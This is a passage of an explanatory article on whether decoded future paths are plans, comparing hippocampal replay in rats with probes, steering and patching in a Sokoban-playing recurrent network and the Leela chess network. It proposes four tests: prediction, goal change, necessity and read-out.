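# When a Decoded Future Path in an AI Agent Is a Plan: Tests Drawn from Hippocampal Replay Research

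## How paths are decoded from animals and from game-playing networks

A decoded path is a route that an experimenter reconstructs from activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists have decoded such paths since the early 2000s, mostly from the rat hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that supports memory for places and events. More recently, AI researchers have decoded moves that networks playing puzzle games and chess have not yet made. In both fields, the decoded path sometimes extends beyond what the rat or network has done so far. This suggests, but does not establish, that the rat or network has a plan, meaning a represented sequence of future actions that guides what it does.

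A decoded route that a rat has not yet run might be a plan, but it might also be a combination of old memories, a forecast that plays no part in the choice, or a by-product of how the cells connect. Four tests help to distinguish a plan from these alternatives. The decoded path should predict later behaviour, change when the goal moves, be necessary for the agent to succeed, and be used by other parts of the same brain or network. These tests combine standards from across the replay literature, and no field has officially adopted them as a set. All four depend on the decoding, so it matters how an experimenter derives a route from electrical spikes or from a few thousand numbers inside a network.

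### Place cells, ripples and replay

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. As a rat runs along a track, the cells with fields on that track fire one after another. Researchers can accurately decode the moving animal's position from the activity of a large enough group of these cells (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018, in the review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*).

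When the rat stops, a different pattern, called the sharp-wave ripple, appears in the local field potential, which is the summed electrical signal that an electrode picks up from the tissue around it. *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (Liu, Henin and colleagues, 2022) describes the pattern's two parts. The sharp wave comes from a burst of input that one region of the hippocampus, CA3, sends to the next, CA1. The ripple is a brief, fast oscillation (110 to 180 cycles per second in rodents) that arises as CA1 cells fire nearly in step. Researchers decide partly by convention what counts as a ripple, and published detection thresholds range from 2 to 7 standard deviations above the background signal.

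Replay is a brief, time-compressed sequence of place-cell firing that traces a path through an environment while the animal is resting or pausing, and it mostly coincides with these ripples. A typical event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers the ground about twenty times faster than the rat did. Researchers first found replay in sleeping rats and later in awake rats that had stopped to eat, groom or linger at a decision point. Awake replay bears most directly on planning, because a choice may follow within seconds. In forward replay, the cells fire in the order in which a running rat would cross their fields, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order.

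The word "replay" is a little misleading, because some of these sequences combine separate experiences into something new. Pfeiffer (2018) points this out in *The content of hippocampal “replay”* but keeps the term for simplicity and consistency with older work.

While a rat moves, its hippocampal activity rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Within each cycle, the place cells trace a short trajectory, called a theta sequence, that starts behind the animal and sweeps ahead of it (Parra-Barrero and Cheng, 2023, *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences*). Replay can reach farther, tracing a path at the far end of the track or in another enclosure.

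### From spikes to a position

The standard method for decoding place cells goes back to *Interpreting neuronal population activity by reconstruction* (1998), which treats decoding as an inverse problem. The experimenter first learns how the animal's location affects the cells' firing, then uses that relationship to infer location from firing.

The first half of the job takes place while the rat runs. The experimenter divides the track into short stretches and works out how many spikes per second each cell fires in each stretch, which gives every cell a rate map. The second half uses the rest periods. The experimenter picks out moments when ripples appear or when many cells suddenly fire together, cuts each of these candidate events into slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and counts every cell's spikes in every slice. Bayes' rule then turns the counts into a probability for each position. *Evaluating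 hippocampal replay without a ground truth* gives the usual formula:

P(x | n) = C × P(x) × f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × exp(−τ[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …])

Here x is a position, n₁ is the number of spikes from cell 1 in the slice, f₁(x) is that cell's firing rate at x on the rate map, and τ is the length of the slice. P(x) is the prior, the probability of each position before considering the spikes. Most replay studies make it flat, so every position starts out equally likely. C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual description of random events that occur at a given average rate.

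Suppose a track has three positions and the experimenter has recorded three place cells. Cell A fires most at the start, B in the middle and C at the end. In one 20-millisecond slice, A does not fire, B fires once and C fires twice.

| Position | Rate of A (per second) | Rate of B | Rate of C | Product of rates for 0, 1 and 2 spikes | Exponential factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
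| Start | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.595 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 5 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 0.549 | 18.7% |
| End | 1 | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.595 | 81.1% |

For the end of the track, A contributes 1⁰ = 1, B contributes 5¹ = 5 and C contributes 20² = 400, so the product is 2,000. The exponential factor lowers the score of positions where the cells are expected to fire more in total, so the absence of spikes also counts as evidence. The decoder gives a probability of about 81 per cent that the rat is at the end of the track.

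Decoding a path takes several slices, because each slice gives only one position. Suppose that two slices before this one, A fired twice and B once, and that in the next slice B fired twice and the others were silent. The same calculation gives the start of the track a probability of 81 per cent in the first of these slices and the middle 88 per cent in the second. Over 60 milliseconds, the decoded position has moved the length of the track, while the rat may have been sitting still at a food cup.

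Any sequence of estimated positions can look like a path by chance, so the experimenter fits a straight line to the estimates (a path at constant speed) and compares the fit with fits to scrambled data. One common scramble randomly reassigns the rate maps among the cells. Three cells allow only six assignments, and two of them, the true one and its mirror image, give equally straight lines here. The toy example therefore cannot rule out chance, and real studies need dozens of cells.

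Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson (2009) used the whole procedure in *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience*. They recorded between 23 and 47 units (cells, or clusters of spikes that may mix several cells) in each of four rats on a 10.3-metre track. They first tested the decoder on running, in half-second windows, and its typical error was 7 to 9 centimetres. Then they applied it to pauses, in 20-millisecond windows. They decoded each window independently, so the decoder could not have smoothed the path itself. To count as replay, an event had to score higher than three kinds of scrambled data, each generated 1,500 times. One scramble shifted the position estimates at random, one swapped the rate maps between units, and one assembled fake events from slices of real ones. Using all three matters because, as Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn, swapping spikes between cells assumes an independence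 that real neurons lack and can let false replays through.

The same recordings show whether a replay is forward or reverse. Many place cells on a track fire only when the rat runs one way, so Davidson and colleagues could decode a running direction along with the position. They classed a replay as forward if the decoded path moved in that running direction, and as reverse if it moved in the opposite direction.

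This decoder is still in use. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* takes it as the reference analysis, and *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* builds it from flight paths instead of runs. The bat study also applies it continuously throughout the rest periods, not just during ripples or bursts of spikes, because a threshold would miss replay-like events that can occur without a burst.

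### Sokoban and the DRC

Sokoban is a puzzle game on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. Moving into a box pushes it one square, if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it and can't reach a target anywhere else. Researchers like the game as a test of planning because one push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

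Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed a network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) that plays Sokoban well. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from reward alone, without a simulator of the game or a program for searching through moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later replicated this work in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their network earned 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 point for each box taken off a target and 0.1 for every step. Their levels have four boxes and measure ten squares by ten, including a border of wall around an eight-by-eight playing area.

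Most studies examine the internals of the DRC(3,3) version. The first 3 is the number of layers, and the second is the number of ticks, or passes through all the layers, that the network makes before each move. It therefore performs nine layers of computation per move. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a unit with a memory that it updates by applying the same small filter at every square of the board, so each square's update depends on that square and its neighbours. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives a pooled summary of the whole board, because information passed only between neighbours would cross the board slowly. After the last tick, a final block converts the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

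Two features make the DRC convenient to decode. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so a route that forms early in a level can persist. Its hidden state, the set of numbers that make up this memory, also has the same layout as the board, so researchers can find what the network stores about a square by looking at the same position in the hidden state. In the agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, each layer's memory is an eight-by-eight grid with 32 numbers, called channels, at every square.

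### Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search, a program that plays out many continuations from the current position before choosing a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. Below, "Leela" means this network, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without the search.

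Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Transformers used as language models have one sequence position for each word or fragment of a word, whereas Leela has one for each of the 64 squares on the chessboard. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which the layers revise in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads that move information between squares, and each head computes how strongly every square should draw on every other. The score for a move depends only on the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. That gave Jenner and colleagues a reason to look for future moves in the numbers for the squares those moves involve.

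Leela processes each position in a single forward pass through its 15 layers, with no ticks and no memory of earlier positions. The original network also took previous positions as input, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it to do without them. Any look-ahead must therefore happen within that one pass. Unlike the DRC, Leela learned by imitating the output of tree searches that an earlier model had run, so search shaped what it learned even though no search takes place when it plays.

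### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers inside it at a given moment. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. Suppose a square on the game board has two activations, 3 and 1. If the weights for "left" are 1 and 0, its total is 3. If the weights for "right" are 0 and 2, its total is 2, so the probe's answer is "left". The main probe of Bush and colleagues uses 160 weights to read the 32 activations at one square and choose among five answers: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. The answers for all the squares, drawn as arrows on the board, make a decoded path.

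Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identify single channels of a DRC whose value at a square can be read directly as a direction of movement, without a probe. For Leela, Jenner and colleagues needed a bilinear probe. It takes the landing square of Leela's immediate move and scores every other square by how well its activations match those of the landing square, using weights learned in training. The highest-scoring square is the predicted landing square of the same player's next move.

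A probe may read information that the network never uses. The other three methods deal with this by changing the network and watching what happens.

Steering means altering activations so that the agent represents a path the experimenter has chosen, then seeing whether it acts on that path. In the example above, adding the weights for "right" (0 and 2) to the activations (3 and 1) turns them into 3 and 3. The total for "left" is still 3 and the total for "right" is now 6. The arithmetic guarantees this change in the totals, so the experiment tests whether the agent's behavior changes too. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues,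 in the 2024 study, raise the chosen direction's total to a fixed level and set the competing totals to zero, because a fixed push may be too weak at one square and stronger than necessary at another.

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component, or the activity stored in it, to find out what the agent can no longer do. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) set one channel's stored value to zero before each new computation, then let the network recompute that channel from the current board. The channel can still respond to the board, but it can no longer carry a route over from one move to the next, so any extra failures are more likely to reflect lost memory than general damage. In a transformer, the target can be as small as a single attention weight. Setting it to zero stops information passing directly from one square to another in one head.

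Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes in a run on a slightly altered input. In one chess puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. This sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The researchers change one detail of the position so that the knight move is no longer best. They then run Leela on the original position, but at one layer they replace the activations for h4 with those from the altered position and let the pass continue. If the knight move loses much of its probability, Leela's choice depended on something stored at h4, where the rook lands only on White's following move. They measure the loss in log odds, in which a drop of one unit takes a move from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent.

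The alteration must be chosen carefully, because a crude one would disturb everything at once. Many small changes were generated at random, and only those with a large effect on Leela's preferred move and a small effect on the output of a weaker version of the network were kept. A change that has little effect on the weaker network is more likely to be one that takes some look-ahead to detect.

### Where the labels come from

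The two kinds of decoding differ most in what the experimenter trains the decoder to predict. For a rat, this is the animal's position during running. The decoder learns which cells fire where, and nothing in its training concerns the future. The experimenter then applies it to activity recorded at rest, assuming that a cell's firing represents the same place when the rat is still as when it runs. The experimenter can't check this assumption for each time slice, because a resting rat has no true replayed position to compare with the estimate.

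To train the Sokoban probes, Bush and colleagues let the agent finish each level, then labelled every square at every step with what later happened there. If a box was pushed right off a square at step 12, that square was labelled "right" at every earlier step back to the last time a box left it. For Leela, the labels come from the principal variation, or best line of play, that accompanies each Lichess puzzle. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because if it were going to play a different move, there would be no reason to expect it to represent the best line.

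A match between a replayed path and the rat's next run therefore can't be a product of the decoder's training. A probe, however, is trained to predict the agent's later pushes, so it may have worked out the route from the layout of the board instead of reading a route the network had already worked out. To test for this, researchers train control probes. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. Network researchers do have the advantage of being able to score a probe on fresh games where the right answer is known.

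A closer counterpart to the rat decoder would be a probe trained only on each box's current position. The experimenter would freeze the game, let the network keep computing, and check whether the probe decodes squares that the boxes have not yet reached.

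## What a plan is, and what else a decoded path could be

Whether a decoded path is a plan depends partly on how we define "plan". Two groups that study the same kind of Sokoban network define the word differently.

### Two definitions

Bush and colleagues study decision-time planning, which means choosing the present action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. For an agent to count as planning, they say, it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

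This is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning, where a planning agent consults an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action would do. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over such a model. The DRC has no separate world model, so the usual definition would rule it out without any examination of its internals. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow. *Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022) gives a similar definition from neuroscience, in which planning means selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". Bush and colleagues' conditions exclude background planning, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its later habits. That exclusion matters for rats, because much of the debate about replay is over whether it serves the present choice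 or later ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 study, separate having a plan from working one out. For them a plan is any sequence of future actions, and a network "causally represents" it if two conditions hold. Write z_t for the network's activations now, s_k for a possible state of the game at some later time k, and a_k for the action the agent takes at that time. The first condition, prediction, requires a simple model m, such as a linear probe, for which

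a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k)

holds accurately enough on average. The second condition, causality, requires the match to survive when the experimenter changes z_t. If the edited activations now read "push this box left", the agent has to push it left.

Search means generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent can therefore have a causally represented plan without searching for it. The two groups disagree about whether the DRC searches.

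To recover the DRC's moves, m needs the future state s_k as well as the present activations. Bush and colleagues tested whether their DRC agent stores a timed list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on the activations for the whole board to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Even with 10,240 weights each, these probes did only a little better than probes that saw the raw board, so Bush and colleagues rejected the idea. The agent's memory is more like a set of arrows, with one direction per square. The arrows give a sequence of moves only when combined with the positions of the player and the boxes, which s_k supplies. The DRC's decoded path therefore fits the definition of Taufeeque and colleagues directly. It fits the other definition only if "sequence" includes a set of arrows that the agent can follow in order.

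The definitions also treat memory differently. Suppose a rat recalls yesterday's route to the food and runs it again, and that altering the memory would alter the run. The rat has a causally represented plan, but it hasn't planned in Bush and colleagues' sense, because it didn't evaluate the route before setting off.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that in familiar surroundings the brain can infer the steps to a goal directly, without simulating paths one after another. That would produce a plan without search. This case is harder because it meets Bush and colleagues' second condition only if settling on a good route counts as evaluating it. It probably could count, since they accept avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation.

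A sequence that runs through a resting brain and only improves choices the next day does not easily fit either definition. Bush and colleagues exclude it outright, and it would usually fail the other definition's prediction requirement because it need not match what the animal does next. Below, "plan" keeps its wide sense of any represented sequence of future actions that guides the agent, whether worked out or remembered, while "planning" and "search" keep their narrower meanings.

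### Why decoding a path does not show that the agent uses it

Philosophers who write about representation commonly hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and the state can be wrong. A tree's rings carry information about its age, which an observer can read, but they don't meet the second condition because the tree doesn't use that information. A successful probe establishes the first condition and leaves the other two open.

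Taufeeque and colleagues make the same point about probes, and their results show how large the gap can be between the information a probe finds and the agent's use of it. They scored each probe with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 100. Then they tried steering the agent with each probe and counted how often its behaviour changed to match the edit.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
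|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the probe for the player's direction, and editing what either probe decodes has little effect. Perhaps the network works out the player's walk from the pushes it plans to make, so the walk can be decoded but mostly doesn't affect what the network does.

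However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the current square of the box or player, and activations elsewhere on the board still held information that contradicted the edit. They also found that the agent resisted edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent for boxes but only to 20.7 per cent for the player's direction.

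Error is harder to establish. A plan can be wrong about the world and still be a plan. Someone who sets out for a bridge, unaware that it has closed, still plans to cross it. In one Sokoban level, the probe at first showed a box going down and right, but the agent later moved it another way. The agent may have represented that route and then dropped it, or the probe may have misread the activations. The F1 score cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts every mismatch with the agent's eventual moves against the probe.

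### Memory of a rewarded route

The simplest alternative to a plan is a memory. If a rat shuttles between two food cups, its next run will look like its previous ones, so decoding can't distinguish a memory of those runs from a plan for the next. Better experiments make the past and future routes differ. In work described by the Simons Foundation (2021), Gillespie found that replay corresponded more often to places where the animal had recently been rewarded than to where it went next.

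*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model of replay that is built on principles of memory and captures existing findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour. The paper also allows that decision-making systems elsewhere in the brain could sometimes use a reactivated memory. A sequence can therefore arise as a memory and still guide a choice. If a rat recalls a route and follows it for that reason, the route is a plan in the wide sense, even though no planning produced it.

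### Learning what each action is worth

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a more detailed alternative, which Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, restate and extend. In this theory, an animal keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a at place s. The value is the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each replayed step is a memory access that updates one such estimate: the animal takes the reward for that step and adds the discounted value of the place where the step leads. It cannot update everything at once, so the theory asks which access would help most:

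priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would collect on each visit to a place because the update changes its choice there. If π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a at place s, then

gain = sum over actions of [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] × Q_new(s, a)

An update that leaves the choice unchanged has no gain, however surprising the news. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit the place, with visits further in the future counting for less:

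need = sum over i of γ^i × P(animal is at s after i steps)

Here γ is the discount per step, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rat stands at the first of three junctions in a maze. At each junction it can go left or right, and both passages lead to the next junction. The rat has always found one pellet in each left passage and none in the right ones, so it goes left. It has just watched the experimenter put three pellets in each right passage, but its stored values do not reflect this yet. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

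Before any replay, the third junction is worth 1, the second 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the first 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. If the rat accesses the right-hand step at the first junction, the value of going right there becomes 3 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 4.71. Going left is still worth 2.71, so the rat switches to going right, and the gain is 2. The gain is also 2 at the other junctions, because both passages lead to the same place, so the value of everything beyond it cancels out. Need is 1 where the rat stands, 0.9 at the second junction and 0.81 at the third.

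| | Priority at first junction | At second | At third | Rat accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any replay | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.62 | First |
| After one access | 0 | 1.80 | 1.62 | Second |
| After two | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | Third |

Each access removes the gain at its junction, because repeating it would not change the choice there again. Need is higher for places the rat will reach sooner, so the place cells for the three junctions would fire in order along the route it is about to take, starting from where it stands. An experimenter would decode a forward path that correctly predicts the next run, even though the rat never compared one whole route with another.

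The same rule can produce reverse replay. If the rat finds unexpected food at the end of a track, at first only updating the last step has any gain, because the estimates for earlier places are still based on old values. That update creates gain for the step before it, and so on back along the track. In Mattar and Daw's simulations, forward sequences came mostly before a run and reverse sequences after it, as they do in rats.

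The theory describes which memories would be best to access, but not how a brain finds them. An animal would have to know the result of an update before performing the update to calculate its gain exactly, so a real brain would need some shortcut.

Antonov and Dayan point out that the original theory is also limited by its assumption that the animal knows its surroundings fully. In their simplest example, one option is known to pay out 51 per cent of the time. The other has an expected rate of 50 per cent, but the agent is very unsure of it. The original rule assigns more gain to updating the known option. Their version assigns more to updating the uncertain one, because the agent might try it, find that it pays out more often, and keep choosing it. Value learning could therefore explain some decoded paths towards places where the animal has never found food, which recall of a rewarded route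 could not explain.

Mattar and Daw count such updates as planning. Neurobriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), a blog summary of their latest review, describes simulating routes and then choosing as one of a wider family of processes in which simulation serves learning. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on timing. If the new value at the first junction leads the rat to turn right a second later, the replay has evaluated an action by its consequences and influenced the choice, which comes close to decision-time planning. If the rat goes to sleep instead, the same three accesses are background planning, even though the decoded paths would look the same.

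### Building a map

A path might also appear because the hippocampus is filling in a map. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) start from vector cells, which fire at a fixed distance and direction from a wall, an object or a reward. They propose that the hippocampus binds this information to each location, recording, for example, that the reward is three steps north of it.

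Their simulations show why such entries would be useful. One network learned to choose the best action from its absolute location, and another from the distances and directions of walls and rewards. Both chose well in the training environment, but only the second chose well in new ones, because a rule like "head for the reward and go round the wall" works anywhere.

Every location needs its own entry. An animal could write the entries by walking everywhere, but that would be slow, and errors in tracking its own movements would build up. Replay could write them from a distance. When a rat discovers a landmark, a replayed sequence running outwards from it could store the right entry for each place along the way. Bakermans and colleagues describe the result as a memory of future behaviour, since each entry implies an action that the animal has not yet taken there.

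In two sets of rodent recordings, replay starting from newly discovered landmarks was followed by new firing fields at remote places. When a landmark moved, replay built a new field at the same distance and direction from it as before.

A map-building sequence would also change when the goal moves, and it could cross ground that the animal has not visited since the change, so moving the goal is not enough to identify a plan. A map-building sequence differs from a plan in when it helps the rat. The entry it stores is useful on the rat's next visit to the remote place, whether or not the rat goes there now. Bakermans told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that the map-building interpretation fits well with older ideas about planning. An animal could plan with such a map, but the sequence that built the map would still not be the plan.

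### Forecasts and signposts

The remaining two alternatives are especially relevant to networks. An agent might forecast its own behaviour without using the forecast to decide anything. For example, knowing which boxes it will push would help the DRC estimate future reward, even if that knowledge didn't affect the pushes. Such a forecast would predict later behaviour very well, and it would change when the goal moved because the behaviour would change.

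Brains have reasons to forecast too. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal model that predicts coming observations to account for sensory input before it arrives. A rat might anticipate the next stretch of corridor just to notice if something is out of place.

The other possibility is that the experimenter constructs the path from information that doesn't represent one. For example, an agent could store a value or a preferred direction for every square and move to the best neighbouring square each time. An experimenter who starts at the agent's position and follows these preferences will draw a line to the goal, even though the agent doesn't represent that route. Similarly, a geographer with a height map can predict the course rain will take down a hillside to the river, though nothing in the hill represents it.

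This objection could be raised about the signposts in the DRC, but a value map would give a best direction from everywhere, including places where the agent will never go. In the DRC, the probe usually finds no arrow on squares off the boxes' routes, and the arrows it does find tend to form connected lines from particular boxes to particular targets. The network's memory therefore singles out a route. The question is more open for rats, because the order in which a replay event visits places could come from the values, as it does in the junction example.

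### The dispute over awake replay

Van der Meer and Bendor (2025), in *Awake replay*, reviewed the evidence from rodents and found only marginal support for the long-held view that awake replay helps animals decide where to go. They argue that it instead lets the animal learn from imagined experience for use in later behaviour, and tags memories so that sleep can strengthen the important ones first. Both effects would take place outside the hippocampus, in the circuits that receive its output.

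Some human evidence suggests something similar. Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues (2025), in *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, scanned people during ten-second breaks in a task. The replay they found was related to how well people had learned to predict the sequence of events, but not to whether they knew the sequence explicitly. That looks more like training than like consulting a route, although the replay was measured in the visual cortex, and a ten-second break in such a task differs from a pause at a fork in a maze.

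Defenders of planning can reasonably reply that replay may have more than one function. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose that its role shifts with the demands of the task and the animal's level of arousal. If so, most replay could be unrelated to the next choice, while some of it guides that choice when the animal has something to work out. Averaging over all pauses would then make the planning events hard to see, especially in a rat that has run the same maze for weeks and may have little left to plan.

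They can also point to evidence that brains simulate the future when deciding. Across species and recording methods, Mattar and Lengyel find that the brain represents future states in a way that fits a family of planning algorithms that focus on a few options, look only a limited number of steps ahead, and work through one thing at a time. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes an unusually direct case. People learned a loop of nine objects and then received offers, each specifying a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the count. To value an offer, they had to go round the loop object by object. Magnetic recordings from outside the head showed them simulating these steps as they deliberated.

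This makes it hard to maintain that brains never plan by running through sequences, but it does not show that a rat's ripples are such sequences. Mattar and Lengyel judge the data too thin to settle how the brain's algorithm works in detail. And if the reply lets defenders reassign any replay that fails to match the next choice to memory or learning, no result would count against planning. To avoid that, they need to specify in advance which events should guide a choice, such as those at a fork just after the goal has moved, and test only those.

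### Where the four tests come from

Each of the four tests addresses one or more of these alternatives. The first is whether the path predicts later behaviour, which corresponds to Taufeeque and colleagues' prediction condition. This is the traditional argument for planning, and its supporters cite studies in which animals replay the route they are about to take. The test of moving the goal follows from the definition of planning as choice by desirable outcomes, since a route to the old food cup is no longer desirable once the cup is empty.

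Experiments that interfere with the sequence test whether it is necessary. Antonov and Dayan cite evidence that replay causally affects memory performance, but the timing of the interference matters because an effect on memory could help a later choice without affecting the present one. Read-out is the use of a represented path by later parts of the same brain or network. It needs its own test because a path can be decoded without being used. Nalluru and colleagues note that the measures that matter in a brain are the ones its own downstream neurons can use, which may not be the ones a human observer can easily plot.

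| Alternative to a plan | Tests it could pass anyway | What would tell it from a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a rewarded route | Predicts behaviour, if the animal repeats itself | Moving the goal: the path still leads to the old reward |
| Learning values for later | Predicts behaviour; changes with the goal | Necessity, with careful timing: blocking the sequence just before a choice spares that choice and harms later ones |
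| Building a map | Changes with the goal | Prediction: the path need not match the next run. Necessity: blocking it does harm on later visits to the places it covered |
| Forecast that guides nothing | Predicts behaviour; changes with the goal | Necessity and read-out: removing or editing the forecast leaves the agent's actions as they were |
| Value or preference map | All four | None of the four alone; check whether squares off the route also carry a preferred direction |

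## Does the decoded path predict what the agent does?

An agent with a plan usually carries it out, so a decoded path that is a plan should predict the route the agent takes next. The prediction has to hold trial by trial and be more accurate than one based only on the agent's past behaviour, its current input and how often it takes each route.

### What agreement is worth

One way to run the test is to compare two statistical models. Let r be the coming route, h the agent's past behaviour, x its current input and d the decoded path. One model estimates the probability of each route from h and x alone, and the other also uses d:

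P(r | h, x) against P(r | h, x, d)

Both models can learn how often the agent takes each route. The decoded path passes if the model that uses it better predicts trials not used to fit the models.

A decoded path can often match the agent's choice just because both favour the same option. Suppose a rat runs to the left arm of a maze on 80 per cent of trials, and the replay before each choice also traces the left arm 80 per cent of the time. If replay and choice are independent, both will be left on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of trials and both right on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. They will agree on 68 per cent of trials, and an experimenter who expected 50 per cent would wrongly conclude that replay predicted choice.

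Suppose the experimenter records 200 trials, and replay and choice agree on 75 per cent of them. Each still favours the left 80 per cent of the time.

| | Replay left, run left | Replay left, run right | Replay right, run left | Replay right, run right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 68% |
| Observed | 135 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 75% |

Chance alone would produce agreement this high in about one experiment in fifty, so replay and choice are probably linked, but the link is weak. After a replay of the right arm, the rat runs right on 15 of 40 trials (37.5 per cent), compared with 20 per cent overall, so it is still more likely to run left. An observer who always predicted left would be correct 80 per cent of the time, while one who always predicted the replayed arm would be correct only 75 per cent of the time. Knowing the replay removes about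 4 per cent of the uncertainty about the next run, measured as entropy. If replay and choice had each been split evenly between the arms, the same 75 per cent agreement would have removed about 19 per cent.

Past behaviour can be just as misleading. When a rat shuttles between two food cups, its earlier runs already predict the next one, so a replay that matches the next run doesn't improve the prediction.

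The test works better for an adopted plan than for a candidate path. An agent weighing two routes may represent both, but it can take at most one. Still, if candidate paths inform the choice, representing a route should make the agent more likely to take it, or less likely if the agent tends to represent routes to reject them.

### Rats heading for a remembered well

The best-known evidence that replay predicts behaviour comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. Rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between an unpredictable well and a "Home" well, which changed only from day to day. The rats reached Home faster and by shorter paths than they did the unpredictable wells, which shows that they remembered where it was.

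Pfeiffer and Foster recorded four rats on two days each, with 103 to 250 active cells per session, and found 2,028 replay events that traced a path across the arena. At a series of increasing distances from the rat, they measured the angle between the decoded path and the path the rat then ran, where zero meant the same direction. They did the same for the path the rat had just taken. When the rat was away from Home, the angles clustered around zero for the future path and were much more spread out for the past one.

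Matching the coming path better than the past path is a fairly weak test. These replays tended to end at Home, and the rat usually went Home next, so two separate tendencies could produce a match, as they did with the left arm in the example. Another result makes that explanation less likely to be the whole story. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was never in the same place twice, so each journey Home paired a start and a goal for the first time that day. Replay still matched the coming path better than the past one, and the rat could not have been replaying an earlier run along the same route that day.

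Stronger evidence comes from runs in which the rat left a well and went somewhere other than Home. Replays before those runs also matched the coming path, and they represented Home less strongly than replays before runs to Home did. A fixed habit of replaying the way Home would not change with the rat's next destination. The replays also matched the coming path better than they matched the direction the rat was facing, so the rats were not simply replaying whatever lay in front of them.

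These results show an average tendency across events. They do not measure how often someone could have predicted the rat's destination from the replays before a run, or how much more accurate those predictions would have been than always guessing Home.

### Replay before right and wrong turns

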